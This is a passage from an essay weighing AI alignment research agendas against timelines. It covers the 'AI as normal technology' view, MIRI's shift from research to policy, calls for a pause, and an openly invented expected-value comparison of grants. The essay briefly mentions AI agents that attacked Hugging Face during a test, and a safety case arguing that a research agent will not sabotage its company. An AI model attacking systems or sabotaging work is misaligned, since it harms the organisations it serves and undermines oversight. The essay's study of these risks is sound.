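The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to comparing the agendas with forecasts of what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because it depends on how fast people, firms and laws change. They compare AI with electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings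 and working practices around them.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, very capable AI might exist in 2028 but not have much power over the world until the 2040s or later. Agendas with a lag of 19 or even 29 years could then mature in time. They also think people can keep control by deciding what AI systems may do and by making institutions more resilient, which reduces the need for a new science of alignment.

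Their argument fits most of the economy well, and the slow adoption of secure software supports it. It is weaker for the companies that build AI, because they can use a new model before anyone else has bought it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before customers had adopted them. If the greatest danger comes from AI companies using AI to build more powerful AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Naam's figures suggest that even these companies can't yet hand over long stretches of real work to AI, but they can change their practices much faster than a hospital or a bank.

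### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI studied agent foundations from 2013, turned to engineering in 2017, and then spent several years looking for a better plan. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it had made policy and public communication its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because governments and the public had proved more willing to listen than it expected. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

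MIRI based this on its judgment that most alignment work avoids the central difficulties and its expectation that very capable AI would come soon, not on the history of other fields. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast for such AI was nine years away, or about 2032. Even a lag of 19 years would take MIRI's own 2014 agenda to 2033, just past that date. Soares and Fallenstein presented the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2017), where they wrote that very capable AI systems "may be decades away" and that it was prudent to start early.

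In a dissenting note in the update, one writer argued that MIRI is better suited to research than to campaigning, and wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as measurements that safety standards could use within a year or two. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

MIRI is well placed to judge that its own projects failed, since it had good reason to hope they would succeed. Its verdict on everyone else's work is more debatable, because it depends on the view that methods developed on weaker systems won't carry over to much smarter ones. MIRI (2025) says it still supports a small amount of technical alignment work.

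### Quick work, slow work and more time

Someone who expects very capable AI by 2028 could instead fund only technical work that could help within a year or two, such as fixes for known faults, better tests and tighter security around agents. The incidents of 2026 make this work more attractive, because better isolation might have stopped the Hugging Face attack without any new theory. But if all researchers do this and very capable AI arrives in 2045, they will have spent two decades without building the foundations they then need. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when events take longer.

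Others want more time. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the founding papers of three of the five agendas, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI.

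How much delaying superintelligence would help depends on how long alignment agendas take to mature. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would delay it from 2030 to 2040, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. If agendas take 19 years, none of the five would mature by 2030, but four would by 2040 and the fifth would in 2041. If they take 29 years, even the oldest would not mature until 2043. In that case, the ten-year delay would help existing agendas only if governments also used it to speed up the research, or if partial results proved useful.

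According to MIRI's 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people at today's level of ability should not attempt alignment at all. They want time to find ways to make people much more intelligent, and would rather leave the problem to those people.

### A low chance can still be worth funding

An agenda that will probably mature too late may still be worth funding. Suppose very capable AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2045, and a funder can afford only one of two grants.

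The first grant supports quick work. Whenever AI arrives, the grant adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a useful result, and that result would reduce the chance of disaster by 1 point. Its expected benefit is

0.10 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points.

The second grant supports slow work on a theory. It achieves nothing if AI arrives in 2030. If AI arrives in 2045, the grant adds 5 points to the chance of success, and success would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 points. Its expected benefit is

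0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points.

The slow grant is worth twice as much as the quick one, even though it has only a 2 percent chance of making the difference in time, compared with 10 percent for the quick one. If the chance of a late arrival fell to 20 percent, the two would be equally good, and below that the quick grant would be better. A funder who believes the AI Futures Project should therefore favour quick work much more than one who believes FRI's panel.

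By the same calculation, delay and slow research each make the other more valuable. If a treaty raised the chance of a late arrival from 40 to 60 percent, the slow grant's expected benefit would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points, while the quick grant's would stay the same.

All these numbers are invented, and the slow grant looks better only because its result is assumed to be ten times as valuable. Anyone can justify a favourite project by imagining a large enough benefit, so funders should ask what a finished result would allow developers to do. For debate, the answer is fairly specific. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out an argument that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work. The argument needs four things to be true: the agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate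 some errors. Each still depends on unsolved research problems, seven years after the founding paper, but a funder can at least ask which of those problems a grant would help to solve.
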